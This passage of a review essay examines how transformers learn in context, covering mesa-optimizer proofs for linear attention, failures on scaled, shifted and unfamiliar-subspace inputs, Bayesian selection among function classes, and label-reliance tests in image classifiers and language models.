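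They prove that training can turn this network into a mesa-optimizer. The proof assumes that the weights start in a suitable diagonal pattern and that the starting vector meets a condition, which holds, for example, if its coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. Under these assumptions, the trained network takes exactly one gradient step, starting from zero, on the squared error of predicting each item it has seen from the previous one. As the training sequences get longer, the step size approaches the ratio of the average of x⁴ to the average of x⁶, where x is a coordinate of the starting vector.

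This step size is often wrong for an individual sequence. If the starting coordinates are Gaussian with variance σ², the step size is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶), or 1/(5σ²). After a long prompt, the network's prediction for each coordinate is the true value multiplied by the step size and by the square of that coordinate's starting value. This square averages σ², so the prediction is on average one fifth of the true value. The network gets a coordinate right only when its starting value is about 2.2σ from zero, and further examples don't help. Simulations with three values of σ also gave an average of one fifth.

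The same kind of network can solve ordinary regression with Gaussian inputs. A regression prompt contains many independent inputs, and their average squared size is nearly the same in every prompt, so one step size suits them all. Zheng and colleagues instead generate each sequence from a single starting vector, and every later vector has the same size as the first. A sequence that starts small therefore stays small, and a longer prompt can't average this out.

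Zheng and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the mesa-optimizer to succeed. A starting vector with a single nonzero entry, equal to c or −c, meets this condition. Every sequence then has the same scale, so the learned step size of 1/c² is correct, and in simulations the predictions converged to the truth. Gaussian, gamma and Poisson starting values fail the condition.

The network in this example is provably a mesa-optimizer in the paper's sense, and its mesa-objective is sensible, yet it still gets its own training problems wrong. Wrong answers on an unfamiliar prompt are therefore not enough to show that the inner objective is wrong.

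The proof covers only one linear layer and certain starting vectors. When every sequence starts from a vector of ones, Zheng and colleagues prove that the network does not learn plain gradient descent. In simulations it learned something closer to gradient descent with a preconditioner. They suggest deeper networks could overcome the limit on accuracy by taking several steps.

### Larger and shifted inputs in full transformers

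The same arithmetic can be used to test full transformers. If the inputs are three times as large as in training, one step with η = 1 would produce 64 times the error of answering zero, and five steps with η = 0.6 would produce millions of times the error of answering zero. A transformer whose error on such prompts is far smaller can't be running either of these procedures.

Garg and colleagues report that in-context learning is possible both when prompts differ from the training prompts and when a prompt's final input differs from the examples before it. Changing only the final input should be easier for a model that first estimates w, because the examples stay the same and so does the estimate.

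In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by factors from 0.5 to 10. The transformers' error on the last prediction grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from the training scale, while the error of least squares and ridge regression barely changed.

Some of this growth comes from the larger outputs alone. If a model recovered the same slightly wrong w at every scale, its squared error would be 100 times higher at s = 10 than at s = 1, because the outputs are ten times as large. Least squares avoids this because it makes essentially no error on noise-free data. Dividing each error by the error from always answering zero would show how much worse the estimate of w gets.

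When Hill and colleagues trained another transformer on inputs of several sizes (s = 1, 2 or 3), its error rose much less at unfamiliar scales. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that large nonlinear transformers were more robust than their one-layer network, especially after training on varied input distributions. A deep network can measure the size of the inputs in the prompt and use that in later layers, which a single fixed matrix cannot do. But if the training inputs are always the same size, training does not push the network to learn this.

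Shifting the mean of the inputs is a harder test than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained transformers on 10-dimensional inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. They then moved the mean of every coordinate to 2, which they call a mild shift, or to 4, which they call severe. The mild shift raises the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50. Only about one training input in four million is that long, but most inputs in a shifted prompt are near that length or longer.

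Gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail badly on these prompts. The shift stretches the inputs only along the direction in which all coordinates rise together. Their average squared size in that direction goes from 1 to 41 under the mild shift and to 161 under the severe one. Under the mild shift, one step with η = 1 would therefore overestimate that component of w by a factor of 41, and its error would be more than 1,000 times that of always answering zero. The transformers' performance, however, declined gradually under the mild shift. Under the severe shift, they no longer learned from the examples.

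Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared the transformers with a simpler network designed for the problem. It summarizes each input-output pair, averages the summaries, and combines the result with the new input, so the order of the examples makes no difference. This network also learned in context on familiar prompts, though less accurately than the transformers, but it became erratic under the mild shift. Within each type of network, the models that did best on familiar prompts weren't reliably the best on shifted ones. They note that behavior on prompts the training loss hardly covers depends on the architecture and the training method.

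Transformers can learn to handle inputs with a large mean if they see them in training. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on inputs from a gamma distribution, which are always positive and here averaged 2 per coordinate, the same mean as in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's mild shift. The transformer performed almost identically to least squares. It also stayed close to least squares when each input was correlated with the one before it.

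Cao and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same input distribution, so these experiments don't test robustness to an input shift, despite the study's title. Their conclusion that transformers are much less sensitive than classical methods to the geometry of the inputs goes beyond these results, which show the transformer matching least squares. Their network had the same depth, width and number of attention heads as Hill and colleagues' network, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why such models fail on unfamiliar inputs.

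The transformer showed clearer advantages in the study's tests that varied w and the noise. When the entries of w were always positive, the transformer beat least squares with up to about 30 examples. Cao and colleagues suggest that it infers the distribution of w from the prompt, but a model trained on positive entries could have learned to expect them. In a test with noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, extra examples didn't help least squares or ridge regression, but the transformer kept improving. The models in that test were trained on absolute error instead of squared error, which makes them less sensitive to extreme outputs.

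### Inputs from directions that training never used

In their main experiment, Hill and colleagues changed the direction of the inputs without changing the inputs' variance in the directions in which they vary. The inputs had 20 dimensions, and each prompt had 40 examples. In training, all the inputs lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, while w could point anywhere. They then tested the transformer on inputs from the same subspace, from the 10 dimensions perpendicular to it, and from the whole space.

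The transformer did well on the training subspace and badly on the other two. Its error rose gradually as the inputs shifted from familiar to unfamiliar directions. Training for two or three times as long did not appreciably change the models' performance.

The unfamiliar part of each blended input influences the transformer's predictions. Hill and colleagues ran least squares on these inputs with the unfamiliar part removed, and the errors didn't match the transformer's. They would have matched if the transformer did least squares on the familiar part and ignored the rest.

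Hill and colleagues also found a difference inside the network. A transformer represents each position in the prompt as a vector that every layer modifies. The researchers collected these vectors just before the final output step and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the vectors' size. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same in every prompt. On prompts from the perpendicular subspace, the vectors were spread over more directions, and these changed from prompt to prompt.

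This pattern, which they call a spectral signature, detects unfamiliar prompts fairly well. They defined a range meant to include 95% of familiar prompts, and 94% of new familiar prompts fell inside it, compared with 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on inputs from the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on the training data, not on the subspace itself. A weaker signature was also associated with higher error. But the signature doesn't show which calculation the network performs on familiar prompts, or which part of it goes wrong on unfamiliar ones.

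### Does the subspace test rule out gradient descent?

Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar regression rules cannot explain how these transformers generalize. The case against exact least squares is strong. If all the inputs lie in the perpendicular subspace, ten noise-free examples are enough to determine the component of w in that subspace, and least squares would find it.

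The test is also evidence against plain gradient descent with one step size for all directions. Inputs from the perpendicular subspace have the same variance along each direction as the training inputs had in their own subspace, so a step size that works in one subspace should work equally well in the other.

Their second argument is weaker. Even on familiar prompts, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were more examples than dimensions. But least squares is exact on noise-free data, apart from rounding, so any approximate method compares very poorly with it. Their ridge regression baseline fell short in the same way. Gradient descent would too if it ran for only a limited number of steps, which is all that a network with a limited number of layers can perform. The gap is evidence that the transformer doesn't compute an exact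 solution, but it could still be computing an approximate one.

Another experiment supports the view that the model performs a kind of regression. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it on noise-free ones, where it performed much like ridge regression and worse than least squares. They correctly take this as a sign that the model depends on its training data, but ridge regression is also the ideal predictor for the noisy training problems.

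Neither argument rules out gradient descent with a preconditioner. Hill and colleagues didn't include one in their gradient descent baseline, and training on a subspace would leave part of the preconditioner undetermined. This is an inference from the formula for the one-layer network, and none of the papers discussed here makes this inference about the subspace test.

Take two dimensions, with all training inputs along the first axis. The network's estimate is A multiplied by the average of y_i x_i, where

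A = [a b; c e]

with a and b in the first row and c and e in the second. Both the average and the new input lie along the first axis in training, so the prediction depends only on a. Training sets a to about 1. The loss doesn't change at all with b, c or e, so its gradient never moves them.

On inputs of the same size along the second axis, the network predicts the right answer multiplied by e, which still has its initial value. If e is near 0, the network predicts close to zero for every input. If e is 1, it is correct, and if e is 5, its squared error is 16 times that of predicting zero. In each case it takes a gradient step on the squared error of the examples in the prompt, exactly as it did in training, so its objective stays the same even when the optimizer fails, as with the doubled inputs.

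It is uncertain how much of this applies to a 12-layer transformer. If the transformer computes its preconditioner from the prompt, as in the deeper construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the preconditioner should adapt to the new subspace. The failure would then be evidence against gradient descent after all, unless the problem arises earlier in the network. The transformer first multiplies each input by a weight matrix, and training on a subspace barely constrains how that matrix treats the missing directions. Later layers would then receive the inputs in an unfamiliar form, whichever algorithm they implement. The test therefore shows that the network as a whole doesn't do least squares, but not which part is responsible.

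Hill and colleagues saw nearly the same failure when they restricted w to a subspace instead of the inputs, and they consider the analysis identical. But the causes are probably different. If every training w lies in a subspace, a model lowers its training loss by treating w as having no component outside it, much as models trained on narrow caps did better by using the cap. When the inputs are restricted instead, this doesn't lower the loss, because the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the missing directions.

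A similar experiment could test the preconditioner account. In the one-layer network, the implied weight vector for long prompts from the missing subspace is always the true w multiplied by the same matrix, even if that matrix is a bad one. Hill and colleagues found the implied weight vector of a transformer with a restricted w by giving it many new inputs after the same examples and fitting a linear rule to its answers. Doing the same to the model with restricted inputs, for many different w, would show whether one matrix explains all the wrong answers or they follow no common rule.

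## What does a model trained on several kinds of function do with a prompt that fits none?

A model trained on several function classes has to do model selection, which means working out which class the examples in a prompt come from, as well as which function. This makes a new kind of unfamiliar prompt possible, one whose examples come from none of the training classes. The model might answer such a prompt confidently as if the examples came from a class it knows, or produce output that follows no class. These failures are very different, but both can produce a high average error.

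### Weighing function classes

For training on a mixture of m function classes, Panwar and colleagues give the ideal predictor as

prediction = β₁M₁(P) + ... + β_m M_m(P), where β_i = α_i p_i(P) / Σ α_j p_j(P)

Here P is the prompt, and M_i(P) is the best prediction if the examples come from class i. α_i is the share of training prompts that come from class i, and p_i(P) is the probability density of the prompt under that class, averaged over its functions. By Bayes' rule, β_i is the posterior probability of class i. dMMSE weights individual training vectors in the same way.

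Suppose a model trains on lines, y = ax, and cosines, y = b cos(2πx), in equal shares. The inputs, a and b are all standard Gaussian, and the noise variance is 0.25. Now give the ideal predictor a prompt that is half of each:

y = 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx) + noise

Excluding noise, the best line has an average squared error of 0.125 on these examples, and the best cosine has 0.25. Each example therefore adds about 0.25 to the log odds in favor of lines, which is the difference between the two errors divided by twice the noise variance. In a typical prompt, the odds are about 9 to 1 after 10 examples, 100 to 1 after 20 and over 15,000 to 1 after 40. The prediction settles on the line 0.5x, and its error stays at 0.125, a third of the error from always predicting zero.

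The posterior probabilities must add up to one, even when none of the classes fits the prompt. When the outputs are noisy, the formula therefore predicts that the model will confidently apply one of those classes rather than produce erratic output. Without noise, the formula soon becomes undefined for such a prompt, as it did for tasks outside a cap.

On familiar prompts, trained transformers can follow the formula closely. Panwar and colleagues trained one on 10-dimensional regression with two classes. The first entry of w was always 3 in one class and always −3 in the other, and the remaining entries were Gaussian. The w implied by the transformer's answers was almost identical to the ideal mixture's estimate at every prompt length. For mixtures that included neural networks and decision trees, they made a less direct comparison and found that the transformer performed about as well as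 transformers trained on each class alone.

The shares α_i matter too. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of sines and cosines to test whether the models would favor low frequencies, as neural networks often do during ordinary training. The models favored low frequencies when these were more common in the training data, but not when all frequencies were equally common.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) prove in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the class disappears exponentially fast as examples accumulate. After that, its error depends on how hard the true class is to learn. But the theorem assumes that the test function comes from the training mixture. In the example with the line and the cosine, the uncertainty also disappears exponentially fast, but the predictor settles on a wrong class.

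### How a transformer could select an algorithm

The formula describes ideal predictions without saying how a network might compute them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, construct transformers that choose between learning algorithms within a single forward pass. Their main construction does what a statistician would do with a validation set:

1. Split the examples in the prompt into a training part and a validation part.
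2. Run several algorithms on the training part, such as ridge regression with K different penalties.
3. Measure each result's error on the validation part.
4. Output an average of the results whose error is close to the lowest.

Steps 3 and 4 need only three layers. Bai and colleagues apply the method to linear regression in which the noise level varies from prompt to prompt. The ideal predictor is a weighted average of K ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the examples in a complicated way. The construction never computes those weights, but for long prompts its expected error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most order (log K / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many examples.

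In a second construction, one attention layer with six heads first checks whether every output in the prompt is either 0 or 1. If so, the transformer performs logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification. Otherwise, it performs least squares.

Bai and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on prompts with two noise levels. A single transformer came close to the ideal ridge regression at each level, which ridge regression with a fixed penalty cannot do. Transformers trained on only one level did worse on the other.

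The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Panwar and colleagues doubt that a separate selection step is needed, because in the Bayesian formula recognizing the class and solving the problem are a single calculation. Both accounts predict good performance on familiar mixtures, so that performance can't show which is correct.

Both also predict substitution on a prompt that fits no class. The validation method picks the algorithm with the lowest error, however high that error is. A transformer could in principle do better, since Bai and colleagues show that a transformer can test for a linear relationship and predict only when the signal is strong. But if every training prompt fits some class, learning when to abstain does not lower the training loss.

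### Mixtures of lines, sparse functions, networks and sinusoids

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested what trained transformers actually do. Their main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and trained on about a billion prompts without noise. They used four function classes:

- dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are nonzero
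- sparse linear functions, in which only a few of the 20 are nonzero
- small neural networks with 100 hidden units of the ReLU type, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged
- sinusoids of one variable, b cos(2πωx), with a random height b and frequency ω

Each training prompt used a single function from one of two classes, and the researchers varied the share of prompts from each class. They scaled the functions to give outputs from both classes the same variance, so the size of the outputs didn't reveal the class.

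Having to select between function classes barely raised a model's error on prompts that fit one of them. A model trained half on dense linear functions and half on linear functions with 2 nonzero coefficients had nearly the same error on each class, at every prompt length, as a model trained on that class alone. Other proportions gave similar results as long as neither class was very rare. Mixing dense linear functions with small neural networks also worked. Models trained on only one class did badly on the other, even when both classes were linear.

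Selection also depended on model size. On sparse prompts, models with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters were clearly worse than the main model. On dense prompts, only the smallest model was worse, and on prompts from neural networks, size made no difference.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested the dense-and-sparse model on linear functions with every number of nonzero coefficients from few to many. With very few or very many, its predictions were nearly identical to those of the sparse-only or dense-only model, respectively. With 3 to 7, its predictions fell between those of the two models. Its error stayed as low as that of the single-class models throughout.

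Exact Bayesian weighting wouldn't produce a blend here, though it does when two classes are about equally probable. The researchers compared the models after 16 noise-free examples. If the true function has 4 nonzero coefficients, three examples are enough to rule out every function with only 2. The sparse class should then have no weight, and the prediction should equal the dense one. The network presumably still gives some weight to sparse functions that nearly fit.

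### Adding a line to a sinusoid

The intermediate predictions might mean that transformers can combine function classes they were trained on. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on lines and sinusoids of one variable, then gave it examples from weighted sums of a line and a sinusoid. They kept the examples fixed and varied the final input, so that the model's predictions traced a curve.

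When one part dominated the sum, the model trained on two classes of function produced reasonable curves. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and didn't follow from the examples. Given such a sum, a model trained only on lines produced roughly the line of best fit.

The ideal predictor would have answered the mixed prompts with a line, a sinusoid or an average of such functions. Strictly, its formula is undefined for these prompts when training is noise-free. But Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with added noise, so the missing noise is probably not the main reason the model answered differently. A more likely reason is that such prompts are too improbable in training to shape the network's response to them.

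The evidence for erratic output consists of curves for individual prompts, with no measure of how often it happens. Some of these curves could also reflect functions the model learned. The sinusoid class contains many frequencies, and a sinusoid with a badly chosen frequency, or an average of several sinusoids, can look erratic. Fitting such functions to the model's curves would test this.

The last test used sinusoids whose frequencies were rare in training. Training frequencies averaged 1, and the probability of one below 0.01 or above 5 was less than one in ten million, or at most about 100 of the billion training prompts. The models did well on moderately unusual frequencies but far worse on those that training hardly included.

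This decline may be due partly to difficulty as well as rarity, since a fast oscillation is harder to recover from a few scattered points, even for a model that saw many fast oscillations in training. The frequency experiments of Panwar and colleagues don't rule this out, because their fastest oscillation had one cycle per unit of x, which was the average in the experiments of Yadlowsky and colleagues. The natural comparison would be a model trained on plenty of high frequencies.

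### A verdict on language models?

The paper drew far more attention than most work on regression prompts. Business Insider described it as a problem for people hoping to achieve artificial general intelligence, and wrote that transformers are not so good at tasks that go "even remotely beyond" their training data. Basic Thinking, in *Artificial intelligence is not intelligent at all say researchers*, took the paper to mean that AI models are in principle not intelligent, but noted that it had not yet been peer reviewed.

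The experiments don't support either claim. The models were tiny compared with the language models behind chatbots, and they were never given any text. They also handled intermediate sparsity, sums dominated by one class, and moderately rare frequencies, so "even remotely beyond" isn't accurate for these small models either.

Yadlowsky and colleagues say that whether their findings carry over to language is an important question for future work. They tried to get closer to a language model by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a word, but the model hardly learned anything. They add that it's unclear what would count as a function class, or a combination of two, in natural language. Their abstract suggests that the in-context abilities of large sequence models may depend more on the coverage of their training data than on any general ability built into the models. This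 hypothesis is reasonable, and it is much weaker than the claim in the headlines.

### Fitting the wrong class well

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that Yadlowsky and colleagues showed that transformers fail on new function classes but did not examine what they do instead. Wang and colleagues trained three transformers, one each on linear functions, quadratic functions (which square every input and combine the squares linearly) and small ReLU networks, and tested each on the other two classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the transformer's training class to the examples in the prompt.

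As the prompts got longer, each transformer's error approached that of the comparison model. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic prompts as a linear model fitted to the same examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer picks a good function from the class it was trained on. This agrees with what Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved for one layer of linear attention.

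The shape of the error curves is more informative than their height. On unfamiliar classes, the linear and quadratic transformers' error peaked at 20 examples, the number of input dimensions. Least squares has the same peak. With 20 examples and 20 coefficients, it has to fit every example exactly, including whatever part of the outputs no linear function can explain, and this makes the coefficients very inaccurate. If the unexplained part behaved like independent noise, it would add five times its own variance to the error at 25 examples but only about 1.05 times at 40. A general failure on unfamiliar prompts would not explain why the error peaks at exactly 20 examples.

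This is the best evidence for substitution, but Wang and colleagues compared average errors rather than predictions, and two predictors can have the same average error while disagreeing on most prompts. Yadlowsky and colleagues measured the distance between predictions for their sparse and dense models, which is a more direct comparison.

Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three classes and tested it on four others: square roots, cubics, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a different activation function. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three single-class transformers. They take this as evidence that the model selects whichever known class has the lowest error on the prompt. But the best single-class transformer was always the one trained on ReLU networks. A model that defaulted to ReLU networks on any unfamiliar prompt would have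 produced the same results, so the test doesn't establish that the model compares the classes. Establishing that would require test functions on which different single-class transformers do best.

They support the selection claim with a theorem about the ideal predictor for a mixture of linear tasks, in which both w and the average input differ between tasks. The predictor starts with some odds between two training tasks, A and B, and after reading the prompt it has

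new odds = old odds × exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_error)

The first term depends on which task's training inputs were more like the inputs in the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the second term is not negative if A fits the examples at least as well as B, so the quality of the fit can't count against the better-fitting task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this task gets most of the weight, and the input term can still favor a task that fits worse. Their numerical check evaluates the formula for the ideal predictor, so it doesn't test whether trained transformers behave this way.

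In a small test of the language model Llama-3-8B, some examples required finding an answer, such as an antonym, and spelling it backwards. The model tended to spell the question word backwards instead, which is a simpler and more familiar task. This looks like substitution. When the examples labeled words by a random linear rule with ten possible labels, the model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. That doesn't look like substitution, because chance-level guessing is hard to attribute to any particular rule.

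### One combination in training

The failure on sums of a line and a sinusoid could mean that transformers of this kind can't handle sums. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by including one kind of sum in the training data. Both models trained on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The baseline also trained on multiples of sin 3x, and the other model on sums of sin x and sin 2x, so both trained on the same number of function classes.

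The table gives the average squared error after 31 to 40 examples:

| Test function | Baseline | Trained on one kind of sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| single functions (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| all four functions | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Training on one kind of sum was enough for the model to handle most of the others. The baseline did well only on sums that resembled something it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sin x and cos x are too similar for their separate contributions to matter. A more exact reason is that any sum of multiples of sin x and cos x is a single sinusoid of the same frequency, shifted sideways.

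The improvement is greater than the Bayesian formula would allow with the actual training classes. The second model fitted sums of sin x and cos 2x, even though these had zero probability in training. This resembles the success of the models trained on wide caps. The network seems to have learned something about adding functions, although it only needed to add one particular pair to minimize the loss.

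The model improved less on products of functions than it had on sums when its training included only one kind of product. It improved further as the researchers added more kinds without changing the amount of training. With four kinds, its error on the product of sin x and cos 2x, which was not among them, was 0.002, compared with 0.023 for the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at a larger scale by fine-tuning LLaMA-3, a language model already trained extensively on text, to fit functions. They used compositions, in which the output of one function is the input of another. The fitted curves again showed that the model couldn't learn new compositions from the prompt if its fine-tuning data contained none, but could if the data contained a few. The earlier training on text didn't remove this limitation.

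### Substitution or no class at all

The baseline's failure on sums looks more like substitution than like the erratic curves Yadlowsky and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues report that a model given such a sum typically follows one of its two parts, which limits the squared error. On products, the model's predictions can be further from the true curve.

A model's behavior should count as substitution only if its answers across many final inputs match a function from a known class, and that function fits the examples about as well as any in the class. No experiment has checked both conditions on a large sample of prompts, so the classification below rests on partial evidence.

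| Training classes and prompt | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lines only; line plus cosine (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | Substitution of a line | Curves for individual prompts |
| Lines and sinusoids; both parts substantial (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | No recognizable class | Curves for individual prompts |
| Dense and sparse; 3 to 7 nonzero coefficients (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | Blend of two classes | Distances between predictions |
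| One class; a different class (Wang and colleagues) | Substitution of the training class | Average error, with a peak at 20 examples |
| Three classes; four new ones (Wang and colleagues) | Probably substitution of a ReLU network | Average error |
| Single sinusoids; sums of two (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly substitution of one part | Fitted curves and average error |

Substitution appears in every experiment where the model was trained on only one class. With several classes, it seems to depend on whether one of them can approximate the new function. A small ReLU network can roughly approximate a cubic or a square root, so the model trained on three classes always had a usable substitute. Neither a line nor a sinusoid can approximate an even mixture of the two, so a model trained on those two classes has no close substitute for it.

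This explanation fits the results but is untested, and the sums in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit it less well, because a single sinusoid can't match a sum of two frequencies either. Part of the contrast could also come from the measurements. Wang and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which would hide erratic answers on some of them, while Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted a few prompts individually. Adding small ReLU networks to a training mixture of lines and sinusoids would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the erratic curves should largely disappear, even though the model would still never have trained on a sum.

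## Do classifiers and language models show the same pattern?

In regression, researchers can write down both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor and check which one a network resembles. But most practical uses of in-context learning involve labels and words. In a classification prompt, items are paired with labels, and the model has to label one more item. It can copy the label from a matching example or recall one stored in its weights, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

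Relying on the prompt and relying on the weights often give the same answer on training prompts, so a high score doesn't show which one a model uses. The reassigned-label test distinguishes them. Suppose a handwritten letter was labeled 212 throughout training. The test prompt contains four drawings of that letter labeled 0 and four of another letter labeled 1, followed by a new drawing of the first letter. The model will answer 0 if it relies on the prompt and 212 if it relies on its weights.

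### Data that favor the prompt or the weights

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) used this test to find which kinds of training data lead to in-context learning. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A 12-layer transformer received eight labeled images and had to label a ninth. In most experiments, every character kept the same label throughout training.

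The training data mixed two kinds of prompts. In "bursty" prompts, the character to be labeled appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other prompts, all the images were random draws, so the model usually had to rely on its weights for the answer.

For the reassigned-label test, Chan and colleagues mostly used characters left out of training, which have no stored label. Accuracy was slightly higher when they used trained characters, where the prompt contradicts a stored label. A separate test of stored labels kept all labels the same as in training and asked about a character that didn't appear elsewhere in the prompt. With random guessing, accuracy is 1/2 in the reassigned-label test and about 1/1,600 in the stored-label test.

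A larger share of bursty prompts made the model better at using reassigned labels and worse at recalling stored ones. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of prompts still bursty, had the same effect, and rotating and mirroring the images to get 12,800 characters strengthened it. Rarer exposure to each character doesn't fully explain this, because the model with 1,600 characters memorized more slowly even after the same number of exposures per character. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one of them within a prompt, also made the model rely more on the labels in the prompt.

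The number of characters thus has much the same effect as the number of tasks in regression. When 90% of prompts are bursty, the other 10% contain examples drawn at random. With 1,600 characters, eight random examples include the right label only about 0.5% of the time, so a model that relies entirely on the prompt will get nearly all of these prompts wrong. Its training loss is therefore higher than necessary, as it was for the transformers that ended up near ridge regression.

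In those experiments all characters were equally common, which isn't true of words. In many languages, the frequency of the word with rank x is roughly proportional to

1 / x^α, with α close to 1

Chan and colleagues applied this formula to the 12,800 characters. At α = 0, where all characters were equally frequent, the model used the prompt and recalled no stored labels. Higher values of α shifted it towards stored labels. At α = 1, it did well on reassigned labels and also recalled the labels of the ten most common characters. It did not memorize the rare characters at any α.

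A model that has both abilities must still produce one answer when they conflict. The usual scoring doesn't show which ability would determine that answer, because it compares only the model's outputs for 0 and 1. If the correct label were 0, a model that gave most of its probability to 212 would still count as correct as long as it rated 0 above 1. When Chan and colleagues scored all possible labels, the models trained with α = 1 did relatively worse, since they produced labels from the prompt less often. The usual scoring therefore measures whether a model can learn from the prompt, but not whether it would do so when the two abilities conflict.

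Chan and colleagues call a model's preference for one source a "bias" because neither source is the correct one. The training labels were fixed, so the prompt and the weights agreed whenever both had an answer. As with the maze whose doors were all red, the training data doesn't determine what the model should do when the two give different answers. Some models also lost their early preference for the prompt as training continued, and Singh and colleagues later studied this transience.

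### Thousands of scrambled digit problems

Each of Chan and colleagues' characters had a stable label, but a classifier can also train on many tasks with conflicting labels. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues built such tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). For each task, they multiplied the images by a random matrix, which scrambles the pixels, and shuffled the ten labels. Every 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. The transformer received a sequence of labeled images from one task and predicted each label before receiving it.

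They trained separate models on different numbers of tasks and compared accuracy at the start and end of a prompt. The results changed in stages:

- With few tasks, the model labeled images from training tasks correctly at once, and further examples didn't help. It failed on new tasks.
- With more tasks, it improved over the course of the prompt, but only on training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues call this task identification.
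- With at least 2^13 = 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new ones, provided the network was large enough.

Task identification corresponds to dMMSE in regression. Regression has no equivalent of the stage before task identification, in which examples don't help even on familiar tasks. This is probably because a scrambled image carries traces of how it was scrambled, so a single image can reveal which of a few tasks it belongs to. Regression inputs give no clue about their task.

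The threshold of 8,192 tasks is of the same order as the thresholds in regression, but this may be a coincidence, because the problems are very different and the result here also depended on network size and batch size. A control experiment suggests why networks switch. When Kirsch and colleagues gave an ordinary network one image at a time, with no labeled examples, the number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. This limit no longer applied to the transformer once it began to learn from the prompt.

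The general solution extended beyond digits. Kirsch and colleagues tested a model trained on MNIST on other sets of images, measuring its accuracy on the 100th image after 99 labeled ones. They compared it with gradient descent that updates a network after each example:

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
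| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (color photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

On clothing, the model did as well as one trained on clothing. Clothing is a large change of inputs, although the scrambling reduces the change somewhat by removing shapes a model might otherwise rely on. On photographs and house numbers, accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. But gradient descent did even worse with so few examples, so the low scores partly reflect how hard these images are.

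Some memorization came before general learning, whereas the regression models of Carroll and colleagues approached ridge first and memorized later. With many tasks, the training loss barely moved for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the model memorized small regularities in the training tasks and got worse on new ones. The plateau disappeared when part of each training batch used one fixed shuffling of the labels, which gave the network something easy to memorize.

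Neither set of experiments shows much about what kinds of wrong answers the models give. A model in the task-identification stage might label a new task's images as if they came from the most similar training task, or it might guess. Kirsch and colleagues measured improvement in accuracy, and that measure can't distinguish reversion to the pretraining prior from a capability failure.

### Flipped labels in early language models

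For a language model, the counterpart of a stored label is the ordinary meaning of a word. The flipped-label test makes the prompt conflict with this meaning. Every positive film review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", and the model has to label another review.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six datasets, with 16 examples per class in each prompt. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with fully flipped ones. If it applied the ordinary and flipped rules equally well, it followed the flipped rule about 84% of the time.

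The accuracy of GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, fell to 50%, the level of guessing, but no lower. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the models dropped the ordinary meaning without replacing it. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a model that follows each rule half the time scores the same as one that guesses.

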